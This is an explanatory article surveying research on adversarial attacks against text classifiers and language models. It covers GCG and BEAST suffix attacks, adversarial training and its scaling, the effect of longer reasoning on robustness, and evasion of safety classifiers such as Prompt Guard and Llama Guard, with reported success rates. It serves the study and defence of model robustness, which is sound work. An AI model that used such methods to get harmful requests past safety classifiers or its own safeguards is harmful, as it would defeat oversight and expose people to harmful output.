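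The right limit depends on what the attacker needs. A student who wants to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker has to keep the grammar intact. Someone who distributes pirated books as altered PDFs does not care if readers notice the changes, as long as they can still read the book. An attacker who writes for a language model is closer to the second case, because no person needs to look at the text.

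An attacker can leave the original words alone and add a string of tokens, which may be gibberish. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) describes a 2019 attack in which Wallace and colleagues used white-box access to find "universal triggers", strings that cause errors on many different texts and can also work on other models. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), now a standard robustness test for language models, also searches for a string to add to a prompt. It uses gradients to shortlist replacements for the tokens in the string, runs the model on some of them, keeps the best one and repeats.

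Added strings largely avoid the dispute over meaning, because every word of the original is still there. The old attack on malware detectors was similar, in that the attacker could only add keywords to a PDF. Added strings also give the search many options, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ strings of 20 tokens. Text classifiers therefore share the instability of image classifiers and can also be attacked by gradient search. But an added string isn't small in any sense that applies to an image, and a person would notice it at once.

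### Training on altered text

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, avoided the problem of discrete words by altering the embeddings during training. They treated all the embeddings in a text as one long list of numbers and moved it a distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

$$r = \epsilon \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}$$

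Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings. The network then learned to give the right label for the altered embeddings as well. The network could have made $\epsilon$ negligible by enlarging all its embeddings, so the researchers rescaled them to a fixed spread.

Adversarial training lowered the classifier's error rate on ordinary film reviews from 7.39 to 6.21 percent, whereas random noise of comparable size lowered it only to 7.20 percent. A variant that penalizes any change in the model's answer, and so can also use reviews without labels, reached 5.91 percent. Adversarial training also improved the word embeddings. In the ordinary network, "bad" was the third-closest word to "good", since the two occur in the same places in a sentence, but after adversarial training it was the nineteenth-closest.

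Miyato and colleagues did not offer this as a defence, because an altered embedding does not correspond to any word and they assumed that an attacker could not reach the embeddings directly. The training also covers only changes up to size $\epsilon$, and the nearest real word may be further away than that. In the two-number example, training with $\epsilon = 0.4$ would cover neither candidate.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested how much protection it gives. They trained their news classifier in four ways and attacked each version with character replacements.

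| Training | Error on unmodified news | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With altered embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With character changes chosen by gradient | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on real character changes worked best and lowered the error rate on ordinary text, but the attack still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. The researchers attribute this mainly to the test attack, which searched more thoroughly than the one used in training, which had to be fast. Image classifiers trained against a weak attack also remained vulnerable to stronger ones.

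Results for synonym attacks are worse. Jin and colleagues added TextFooler's examples to the training data and retrained BERT, which raised its accuracy under attack on film-review sentences from 11.5 to 18.7 percent. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment and found no significant gain, and *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* also reports none from adversarial training. Jin and colleagues made their examples only once, by attacking BERT before they retrained it. Adversarial training on images attacks the current network at every step. Doing the same with synonym attacks would take much more computation, because each attack takes hundreds of queries.

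### Guarantees for word substitutions

Discrete words also give the defender an advantage. If each word has a short list of permitted substitutes, the set of possible attacks is finite and exactly known, though still far too large to check one by one. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed up to eight similar words in place of each word, which gave the median film review $10^{31}$ possible versions.

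Interval bound propagation follows the whole set of permitted word substitutions through the network at once. For every word, it finds the lowest and highest value that each number in the embedding can take among the permitted substitutes. It uses these ranges to compute a range for each unit in the next layer, and so on up to the final score. If the correct label scores highest even in the worst case, no combination of permitted substitutions can change the classifier's answer.

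Suppose a word has the embedding (1, 0.4) and its only substitute has (0.8, 0). The first number lies between 0.8 and 1, and the second between 0 and 0.4. If a unit computes twice the first number minus the second, its output lies between 2 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.2 and 2 × 1 − 0 = 2. Both words actually give 1.6, so the bounds are valid but loose. They allow for embeddings such as (0.8, 0.4) that belong to neither word, and the looseness can grow from layer to layer. Jia and colleagues therefore trained the network to make the worst-case bound on the loss small, and let training rearrange the embeddings so that the bounds would be tighter.

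The networks were tested against the most damaging word substitutions that a search could find. Under these substitutions, accuracy on film reviews was 8 percent for ordinary networks, 35 percent for networks trained with extra altered reviews, and 75 percent for networks trained on the bounds. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 41, 71 and 75 percent. The networks were small by current standards, and none was a pretrained language model like BERT.

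*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) extended such guarantees to BERT with a textual version of randomized smoothing. The method makes many copies of a sentence, replacing words with randomly chosen synonyms instead of adding noise to pixels, and combines the classifier's outputs. It needs only those outputs, so it works with any model design.

Both guarantees hold only for the substitutes on the list. They don't cover misspellings, paraphrases or added strings, such as the suffixes GCG generates.

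### Arabic models in 2026

More recent models remain easy to fool. Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad trained five BERT-type models to tell positive tweets from negative ones, then tested them with six attacks, none of which used gradients (*Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, July 2026). The table shows accuracy under four of the attacks.

| Model | Before attack | Vowel marks added | Letters replaced with lookalikes | Words replaced with synonyms | Sentence paraphrased |
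|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94% | 2% | 0% | 81% | 14% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 94% | 86% | 60% | 14% |
| CaMeLBERT | 95% | 15% | 17% | 70.7% | 22% |
| mBERT | 87% | 45% | 48% | 47.8% | 28% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 65% | 73% | 50% | 11% |

A model's robustness to one kind of change is a poor predictor of its robustness to another. AraBERT was the most fragile of the five models against added vowel marks and lookalike letters, but the most robust against synonym substitutions. When another attack replaced only conjunctions, AraBERT was again the most fragile and fell to 36 percent. MARBERT withstood the letter changes well, perhaps because its developers trained it on tweets with many dialects and mixed scripts.

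Some of these failures differ from those on photographs. The attack with vowel marks did not involve a search for the most damaging letters, so it was closer to random noise, which usually has little effect on image classifiers. The marks were also missing from the training tweets, and a developer could probably undo much of the damage by deleting the marks before classification.

The objection of Morris and colleagues applies to the paraphrases. A summarization model wrote them, and they differed from the originals in 83 percent of their characters. The study reports no check by human readers that the paraphrases kept the original sentiment, so some of the average loss of 76 percentage points may come from texts whose correct label had changed.

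Adversarial training helped most where the attack rewrote words or sentences. Accuracy on paraphrases rose by 33 to 48 points, but AraBERT still scored only about 23 percent with added vowel marks and 21 percent with lookalike letters. The training took 25 to 40 percent longer and lowered accuracy on unmodified tweets by 1 to 2 percent.

Alajmi and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Alshalan and Rekabdar that compared replacing words with and without the use of gradients. Using gradients increased the drop in accuracy from 7 to 37 percent for AraBERT and from 10 to 36 percent for CaMeLBERT.

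## Does a bigger or adversarially trained language model make a more robust classifier?

Adversarial training makes a language model a much more robust classifier, at least against attacks like those used in the training. Increasing the model's size alone doesn't reliably make it more robust. The main evidence comes from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), in which Howe, McKenzie and colleagues turned language models of very different sizes into text classifiers and attacked them. Bubeck and Sellke had given some reason to expect size to help, arguing that most networks have too few parameters to be robust.

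### Classifiers from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters

Howe and colleagues used two families of language models. Pythia is a set of ten models trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, so they differ mainly in size. Qwen2.5 is a newer family trained on far more text. The researchers replaced each model's final layer, which scores every possible next token, with one that scores two labels, then trained the model further on 20,000 labelled examples. The Pythia classifiers had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 classifiers had 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

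The table shows the six tasks and the lowest accuracy that the smallest and largest models reached on unmodified text.

| Task | Pythia, 7.6M | Pythia, 11.6B | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this email spam? | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Is this film review positive? | 86.1% | 95.5% | 95.0% | 96.5% |
| Which assistant is more helpful? | 60.9% | 60.9% | 67.0% | 71.0% |
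| Which assistant is more harmless? | 59.4% | 68.8% | 66.8% | 71.0% |
| Do these passwords match? | 99.5% | 99.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Which word is longer? | 87.6% | 96.0% | not tested | not tested |

The harmlessness task is the closest of the six to what a safety classifier does, and the models did poorly on it. Guessing would score about 50 percent. A classifier that knew the answer for a fifth of the examples and guessed the rest would score 60 percent, and two-thirds of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. Such guesses should be easy to overturn, so the helpfulness and harmlessness results are weaker evidence about robustness than the spam results.

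All three attacks added a short string to the end of the text:

- The simplest one added 10 random tokens and tried again with new ones, up to 1,280 times.
- GCG, the gradient-guided search, looked for 10 harmful tokens separately for each text.
- BEAST, which doesn't use the classifier's gradients, built a string of 25 tokens one at a time and kept the seven most promising versions at each step.

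An attack counted as a success only if the classifier had labelled the text correctly before the attack. In the password and word-length tasks, the added string could not change the correct label, because the instructions said to ignore anything after the second password or word. For the other tasks, the researchers checked a sample by hand. A real attacker could add a much longer string, so these tests don't show the worst case.

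### Size alone is unreliable

On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia classifier almost every time and the largest less than 20 percent of the time. But on spam, a classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 123.7 million. Size made no difference on the word-length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam. The success rates can't be compared between tasks, because the researchers gave GCG 10 steps on some tasks and 2 on others to avoid results close to 0 or 100 percent.

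Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, show a similarly mixed pattern. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three reward models with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, which had probably had no adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, but an attack that inserts sentences worked better the larger the model was.

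In the one test where Howe and colleagues attacked chatbots instead of classifiers, every increase in size made the models more robust. They gave Qwen2.5 chat models harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if the model answered a request it had previously refused. They think size helped because the chat models had undergone safety training, from which larger models learn more per example.

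The benefit depends on the attack, though. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much computation it takes to make Qwen2.5 chat models comply with harmful requests. GCG needed about 20 times as much computation to reach a 50 percent success rate on the 7-billion-parameter model as on the 0.5-billion-parameter one. Some of this increase is because each step takes more computation on a larger model, but GCG's success rate within ten steps also fell, from 99 to 73 percent. With ready-made prompt templates, which take little computation to try, the success rate fell only from 99 to 94 percent.

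### What more computation buys an attacker

The effect of attack effort is much more regular than the effect of size. Howe and colleagues found that the success rate $\rho$ rises smoothly with the computation $\kappa$ that the attacker spends, roughly as

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^b \kappa^a$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each model and task. The left side is the odds of success. Suppose $a$ is 1 and an attack succeeds 1 percent of the time. Ten times the computation multiplies the odds by ten, which gives a success rate of 9 percent. A hundred times gives 50 percent, and a thousand times gives 91 percent. A low success rate in a quick test may therefore only mean that the attacker stopped early.

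A smaller $a$ means that extra computation helps the attacker less. Under GCG, $a$ was generally smaller for larger Pythia models on spam and film reviews, but model size hardly affected it on the password and word-length tasks. Under BEAST, extra computation tended to help more against larger models on spam.

### Training against the current model

Unlike Jin and colleagues with BERT, Howe and colleagues attacked the current version of the classifier in every round:

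1. Attack 200 training texts with GCG and add the results to a growing pool.
2. Draw 1,000 texts, up to 800 of them from the pool and the rest unmodified. In later rounds, favour attacked texts that are recent or that the classifier still gets wrong.
3. Train on these texts, then start the next round with a longer GCG search. The search grows from 8 steps to 64 by the final round.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent. With more rounds, it fell below 5 percent for models of all sizes. Accuracy on unmodified text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarial training on photographs often reduces accuracy.

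Adversarial training also took little computation compared with the language model's original training. In spam detection, a GCG attack that used a millionth of a Pythia model's original training computation on each email succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001 percent of the original computation, the same amount as attacking ten emails, the attack succeeded less than 10 percent of the time.

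Larger models needed fewer training examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more total computation, because each example took more computation to attack and to learn from. A larger model that started out more robust than a smaller one kept that advantage during training but did not increase it.

Larger models may have improved more per example partly because of the experiment's design. To keep compute similar, the largest Pythia model was trained for 5 rounds and the smallest for 60. The attack search grew from 8 to 64 steps over each model's training, so by the fifth round the largest model faced 64-step attacks while the smallest faced attacks of about 13 steps. Stronger attacks make better training examples, which could explain some of the largest model's faster progress.

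### Attacks that the training did not include

A developer rarely knows which attack to expect. Howe and colleagues found that training against GCG also protected models of all sizes against the weaker BEAST attack. Training against random strings helped much less. It reduced GCG's success rate on small models from above 95 percent to below 75 percent, and helped larger models even less. The researchers suspect that small models can improve by learning simple rules about odd text at the end of an input, which larger models no longer need.

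Robustness also depends on where the string appears. The researchers trained classifiers on strings at the end of the text, then tested them with strings inserted 90 percent of the way through. Large Pythia spam classifiers kept most of their robustness, but small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, no model of any size was reliably protected. The researchers ran that test only once per model because it was expensive, but it suggests that the classifiers had learned something closer to discounting the end of the text than to ignoring irrelevant strings wherever they appear.

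Safety training for chatbots can be just as uneven. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a Qwen3 model with a version given additional reinforcement learning for safety. With the additional training, the success rate fell from 98 to 75 percent for an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, but rose from 36 to 67 percent for GCG.

### Who gains when both sides spend more?

Howe and colleagues also asked what happens when developers and attackers both get more computing power. They plotted the computation spent on adversarial training, $D$, against the computation an attacker then needs to succeed on 2 percent of texts, $A$. Both axes were logarithmic, so a straight line with slope $s$ means

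$$A = c\,D^{s}$$

where $c$ is a constant. If the slope is 1, the attacker must double his spending whenever the developer does. For every model size tested, the slope was below 1.

Suppose the slope is 0.5. When the developer doubles the computation used for training, the attacker needs only $2^{0.5} = 1.41$ times as much computation to keep his 2 percent success rate. If he also doubles his computation, his success rate rises. After ten doublings, the developer is using 1,024 times as much computation, and the attacker can keep up by using 32 times as much. The slope was even less favourable to the developer when the attack differed from the one used in training.

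The slope describes how compute requirements grow, not whether the attacker or the developer uses more compute in total. The developer runs adversarial training once, while $A$ is the compute needed to attack a single text. An attacker who needs a new string for each text must use that much compute every time, but one string that works on many texts would greatly reduce the compute per attack.

For the same amount of training computation, larger models took more computation to attack. Howe and colleagues conclude that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more computation than defending it. Part of the trend would appear even if larger models learned no faster. Suppose a model is ten times larger, and each training round and attack step takes ten times as much computation. With the same training computation, the developer can run only a tenth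 as many rounds. If the slope is 0.5, the attacker then needs about a third as many steps, but because each takes ten times as much computation, the total still rises about threefold. The developer also needs more computation to run the larger classifier on every ordinary text.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the public data for the Pythia classifiers and estimated that the computation needed to push the attack success rate below 10 percent grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60 (95 percent interval 0.42 to 0.78). At that rate, a model ten times larger would need about four times as much computation for adversarial training but ten times as much for its original training, so the defence would take a smaller amount of computation relative to original training in larger models. But the estimate comes from the same experiments, in which the training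 schedule varied with size, and Canale does not claim that it holds for frontier models.

The largest classifier that Howe and colleagues trained adversarially had 11.6 billion parameters, so any prediction about frontier models is a long extrapolation. Better methods could also change the slopes. The researchers note that altering a model's internal activations during training takes less computation than running GCG, which might favour the developer.

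### Does longer reasoning help?

The classifiers in these experiments give a label after a single pass through the network. Reasoning models first write out intermediate steps, and a developer can let them write more without retraining them. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether writing more steps makes OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to fool.

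In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text, which the attacker could fill with anything. The attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one. Longer attacks worked better, but at any given length, their success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests with instructions hidden in a web page. Longer reasoning also generally helped a version of o1 that classified images, including photographs altered to fool another company's model.

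The researchers also let the attacker choose embeddings directly by gradient descent, without needing to find real tokens. Longer reasoning helped in nearly all of these tests too, but an attacker who controlled enough embeddings still often succeeded.

Forty human testers then tried to make o1-preview break its content policies, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. Prompts that succeeded at one level of reasoning were also tried at the other levels.

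| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level took twice as many attempts as the lowest. The bottom row is based on 80 prompts per level, so the top three levels differ by only one or two prompts.

Longer reasoning helped little when the rule was unclear. When an attacking program could reword a harmful request freely, it succeeded within a few attempts at every reasoning level. It often removed the harmful intent from the wording, leaving a question the model's policy arguably allowed. Zaremba and colleagues blame a mismatch between the policy and the automated grader. Safety classifiers face the same difficulty, because people often disagree about whether a text is harmful.

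More reasoning doesn't always help, either. At every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5 percent of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical ones, apparently because the model got stuck in unproductive loops. Attackers can also try to make a model reason less, which worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found similar results with 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. One model, QwQ-32B, was explicitly told in its prompt to ignore injected instructions, and the share it ignored rose from about 35 to about 75 percent. Longer reasoning made little difference for openly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70 percent of them whatever the limit.

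The benefit reversed when Wu and colleagues counted unsafe text in the reasoning itself as a failure, as it might be if the attacker can read it. If each token has a probability $p$ of revealing something it shouldn't, the probability of at least one such token among $L$ is

$$1-(1-p)^L$$

With $p$ at 1 in 10,000, this is about 1 percent for 100 tokens and 80 percent for 16,000. In the prompt-injection test, the robustness of one 14-billion-parameter model fell from about 90 percent to below 20 percent by this measure.

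Later work suggests that the effect of reasoning on robustness varies widely between models. *Safety Paradox* (2026) reports that a low reasoning setting cut the success rate of one attack on GPT-5 from 99.0 to 33.7 percent. The success rate stayed above 93 percent on another model, which wrote only about 120 tokens of reasoning at every setting. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps most when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. Adversarial training increases this resemblance, so models that are already robust gain the most from extra reasoning. Less robust models also gained from it when the researchers reduced the perturbation budget.

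## Do safety classifiers such as Prompt Guard and Llama Guard inherit the weakness?

Llama Guard certainly has the weakness. In a test by Meta, which develops it, one version let through 4 percent of harmful text prompts as written, and 72 percent after a gradient-guided search had added a string to each. Whether safety classifiers inherit the weakness depends on what "inherit" means, because there are three possibilities:

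- **Shared cause.** A safety classifier may be fragile for the same general reasons as any other neural classifier.
- **Fragile features from the base model.** Developers build safety classifiers by fine-tuning an existing language model, and the classifier may keep fragile features that this model had already learned.
- **Transfer.** Inputs that an attacker made for another model may also fool the safety classifier.

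### Two designs

Prompt Guard is a small encoder, a network that reads a text and outputs scores for a few labels instead of writing a reply. Meta made it by fine-tuning mDeBERTa, Microsoft's multilingual relative of BERT. According to the model card (the description published with a model) for *Prompt-Guard-86M*, the first version has 86 million parameters in its main layers and another 192 million in its table of token embeddings. That is small enough to run without a graphics processor. The classifier reads at most 512 tokens, so developers have to split longer texts and check each segment.

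The first version of Prompt Guard had three labels: benign, jailbreak and injection. The jailbreak label was for explicit attempts to override the language model's instructions. The injection label was for commands that seem out of place, such as an instruction on a web page to recommend one product above all others. Meta suggested checking users' messages only for jailbreaks, since users are supposed to give instructions, and checking outside content for both.

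Llama Guard has a different task, which is to judge whether a text is harmful. It is a full language model, fine-tuned to write "safe" or "unsafe". Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, describe a version that also accepts images. Its input has four parts:

1. A numbered list of unsafe categories.
2. An instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's.
3. The conversation, including any image.
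4. The required form of the answer, which is "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories violated.

Meta built this version on an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. It covers 13 categories, from violent crimes to false information about how to vote. The training data contained 22,500 examples for prompt classification and 40,034 for response classification, labelled by people or by a much larger Llama model. Meta randomly left out categories that an example did not violate and shuffled the numbering, so that the model would learn to use the list it was given instead of memorizing one.

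Although Llama Guard writes its answer as text, an attacker can treat it like any other classifier. The attacker can compute the gradient of the probability of the answer "safe" with respect to the image's pixels and the prompt's embeddings, then use it to search for changes that raise that probability. Meta publishes the weights of both Prompt Guard and Llama Guard, so anyone can attack them with white-box access.

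### What changed in Prompt Guard 2

In April 2025, Meta released a second version of Prompt Guard in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the new version's training differed from the first's.

Prompt Guard 2 has a narrower scope than the first version. Meta dropped the injection label because it raised too many false alarms when the classifier didn't know what the user wanted or what the application was for. The new version labels prompts only as benign or malicious. A prompt counts as malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it asks for anything harmful. A plainly worded request for help with a crime therefore counts as benign, and a developer needs a classifier like Llama Guard to catch it.

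Meta also changed how the classifier splits text into tokens, to make it harder to disguise an attack with extra spaces or broken-up words.

The third change was to the loss. Besides the usual loss, training now includes a penalty based on energy, a measure of how large the classifier's scores are. In the method that inspired this penalty, the energy for two labels with scores $z_1$ and $z_2$ is

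$$E = -\log\left(e^{z_1} + e^{z_2}\right)$$

If a harmless prompt scores 8 for "benign" and 0 for "malicious", its energy is about −8. If it scores 2 and 0, its energy is about −2.1. Both pairs of scores give the correct label, but the penalty discourages the first pair because it applies to strongly negative energies on harmless prompts. According to the model card for Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, this keeps the classifier from overfitting to the harmless training examples, which makes it more precise on unfamiliar text.

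The table shows Meta's results. The time is for 512 tokens on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

| Model | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms | Attacks prevented on AgentDojo | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 21.2% | 67.6% | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 97.5% | 81.2% | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 88.7% | 78.4% | 19.3 ms |

For the first column, Meta set each model's threshold so that the model flagged 1 percent of harmless English prompts, then measured the share of jailbreaks the model caught. The test prompts came from different datasets than the training prompts.

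The jump from 21.2 to 97.5 percent of attacks caught exaggerates how bad the first version was. It scored a random attack above a random harmless prompt 98.7 percent of the time. But a few harmless prompts also had very high scores, so to flag only 1 percent of harmless prompts, Meta had to set the threshold above the scores of 79 percent of the attacks. This problem hardly affects the 98.7 percent figure, because pairs combining that 1 percent of harmless prompts with that 79 percent of attacks are only 0.8 percent of all pairs. Meta attributes the improvement to the new loss function.

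AgentDojo is a benchmark for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. It contains 97 tasks in which an attacker may hide instructions in the material the agent reads. In its test on AgentDojo, Meta set each detector's threshold so that false alarms reduced the agents' performance on the tasks by 3 percent. The best of three competing detectors prevented 22.2 percent of the attacks. On its developer page for *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta recommends that users of the first version switch to the second.

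### Why these scores don't measure robustness

Both columns of results are averages over attacks written before the test, and nobody changed an attack after seeing how the classifier responded to it. For AgentDojo, Chennabasappa and colleagues applied the classifier to published records of ten language models doing the tasks, all with one type of injected instruction. They acknowledge that this is a narrow class of attacks and that Prompt Guard alone may not be enough against more varied ones.

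A robustness test would ask a different question. If $x$ is an attack drawn from the test set and $\Delta$ is the set of changes an attacker may make, the two quantities are

$$\Pr\big[f(x) = \text{malicious}\big] \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr\big[f(x+\delta) = \text{malicious for every } \delta \in \Delta\big]$$

Meta reports the first. The second can be far lower, as it was for the digit classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues.

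Even an attacker without gradients can exploit the difference by trying repeatedly. Suppose each reworded version of an attack has a 2.5 percent chance of getting past a classifier that catches 97.5 percent of attacks. If the chances are independent, at least one of 100 versions gets through with a probability of

$$1 - 0.975^{100} \approx 0.92$$

In practice, versions of the same attack resemble each other, so the chances aren't independent and the true figure may be lower. An attacker who can use the gradient doesn't have to rely on chance.

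Meta warns about adaptive attacks in both model cards, and notes in the first that publishing the weights lets attackers design attacks against the classifier itself. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) report in *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* that they evaded six detectors, including Prompt Guard, in some cases with a 100% success rate. Meta still considers the classifier worth using, because less motivated attackers tend to use well-known phrases that are easy to detect, and a successful attack has to get past both the classifier and the language model.

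### Meta's attacks on Llama Guard 3 Vision

Chi and colleagues attacked their own classifier, Llama Guard, with the two standard gradient methods, using PGD to alter images and GCG to add strings to text. Both attacks aimed to make Llama Guard label harmful content as safe. The attacker had full access to the weights and also knew the harmful response that the protected LLM had produced. They tested PGD on 100 harmful conversations with images and GCG on 100 without images.

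The table gives the share of harmful inputs that Llama Guard labelled safe. Image changes are measured in brightness levels out of 255. The last column is the attack success rate, calculated from Meta's figures.

| Judged text | What the attacker altered | Missed before | Missed after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with image | Image, up to 8 levels | 21% | 70% | 62% |
| Prompt with image | Image, up to 128 levels | 21% | 82% | 77% |
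| Prompt with image | Image, no limit | 21% | 82% | 77% |
| Response to prompt with image | Image, up to 8 levels | 6% | 22% | 17% |
| Response to prompt with image | Image, up to 128 levels | 6% | 27% | 22% |
| Response to prompt with image | Image, no limit | 6% | 27% | 22% |
| Text prompt | String added to prompt | 4% | 72% | 71% |
| Response to text prompt | String added to prompt | 16% | 30% | 17% |
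| Response to text prompt | String added to response | 16% | 75% | 70% |

With only 100 conversations per attack, each miss rate has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points, but the main differences are much larger.

Prompts with images were harder to judge even before the attack. If a user sends a picture of several objects and asks how to buy "this", the right label depends on which object they mean. On Meta's full test set, Llama Guard caught 62 percent of harmful prompts and 92 percent of harmful responses, so the prompts in the attack test were evidently somewhat easier than average.

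A limit of 8 levels, the usual one for CIFAR-10, was enough to overturn most of the correct answers about prompts. The results for larger changes are less clear, because an attacker with no limit can replace the picture completely. If the harm in a prompt depended on the picture, the new prompt may be harmless, in which case "safe" would be the right answer and the new picture would not be an adversarial example. This problem doesn't affect response classification, because a harmful response stays harmful whatever happens to the image.

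Even when the attacker could change the image without limit, the classifier still labelled 18 percent of the prompts correctly. For an ordinary image classifier, this would suggest a masked gradient or a stalled search. Here it may only mean that the text of those prompts, which the attacker could not change, was harmful by itself.

Chi and colleagues call their results a reasonable upper bound on the classifier's vulnerability in practice, since real attackers will usually know less. That is fair with respect to knowledge, but an attacker who knows as much and has more computation could exceed these figures, because Howe and colleagues found that GCG succeeds more often the longer it runs. An attack designed specifically for Llama Guard might also do better than these standard ones.

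The tests show that Llama Guard has the same kind of weakness as other neural classifiers, but not why. Several proposed explanations would apply. The model rescales each image into pieces that together hold about 3.8 million colour values, so many tiny changes can add up. Scarce data is another possible cause, since the model learned to judge prompts from only 22,500 examples. The spam and harmlessness classifiers of Howe and colleagues, which also started as language models, were vulnerable to GCG too.

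### Why changing the prompt rarely hides a harmful response

Llama Guard appears much more robust when classifying responses than when classifying prompts, but only because the attacker doesn't write the response. When the researchers added the adversarial string to the response itself, the attack succeeded 70 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as when they added it to a prompt that Llama Guard was judging.

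According to Chi and colleagues, Llama Guard relies mainly on the response in this task and largely ignores the prompt. The gradient of its score is therefore steep with respect to the response and shallow with respect to the prompt. Suppose the score for "unsafe" is 6 points higher than the score for "safe". If the best string in the prompt can reduce this gap by 2 points and the best string in the response can reduce it by 9, only the second changes the label. Strings added to the prompt still raised the share of missed responses from 16 to 30 percent.

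To alter the response, an attacker would have to get the protected LLM to answer a harmful request and include the string in its answer. Finding the right string would also be harder than in the test, where the researchers optimized each string for a known response. A real system blocks responses that the classifier flags, so the attacker may never see them and would need a string that works whatever the LLM writes.

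Meta tested this model in November 2024, and the Llama Guard series has since reached version 4. The advantage of judging responses should apply to any classifier that relies mainly on the response, although the size of the advantage will depend on how much the prompt still affects the decision.

### Failing on unfamiliar prompts

Safety classifiers also make mistakes when no one is searching for adversarial inputs. A classifier may miss a harmful prompt because the prompt is unlike its training examples. A developer can measure this poor generalization with an ordinary test set of new prompts. Adversarial weakness shows up only when someone alters an input that the classifier already handles correctly.

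Despite its title, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) mainly measures generalization. Young tested ten safety classifiers on a fixed set of 1,445 prompts, without adapting any prompt to the classifier being tested. About 1,300 of the prompts came from public datasets, and he wrote the other 145 for the study. The table shows accuracy for six of the classifiers.

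| Classifier | Developer | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Alibaba | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | Allen AI | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | IBM | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Meta | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | IBM | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Meta | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Young suggests that the classifiers learned the style of public benchmarks or saw the test prompts during training, though he says he can't prove this.

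The public set also had a much larger share of harmless prompts, about 500 of 1,300, compared with 10 of 145 in the new set. A classifier that labelled everything harmful would have scored about 62 percent on the public prompts and 93 percent on the new ones. A permissive classifier would tend to score lower on the new set, because a smaller share of its prompts are harmless ones that it would label correctly.

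This accounts for nearly all of the fall for Llama Guard 3 8B, which labelled 97.3 percent of all harmless prompts correctly but caught only 21.8 percent of the harmful ones. Young's totals imply that it caught about 22 percent of the harmful public prompts and between 19 and 27 percent of the harmful new ones, so it did poorly on both and hardly got worse. Qwen3Guard-8B did get much worse at catching harmful prompts. By the same calculation, it caught about 90 percent of the harmful public prompts and between 29 and 36 percent of the harmful new ones.

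The mix of harmful and harmless prompts also affects Young's finding that smaller classifiers beat larger ones from the same family. Llama Guard 3 1B was more accurate overall than the 8B version, at 59.9 percent against 48.4, but it wrongly flagged 36 percent of harmless prompts, while the larger model flagged under 3 percent. Because nearly two-thirds of the prompts were harmful, overall accuracy favored the model that flagged more.

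Some of the new prompts are also debatable. Most present a request as business or research, and one asks how to get access to a vendor's database. A reasonable person might not block that request without more context. Young reports that the people who labelled the prompts agreed closely, but also notes that the prompts may favour styles he expected to succeed.

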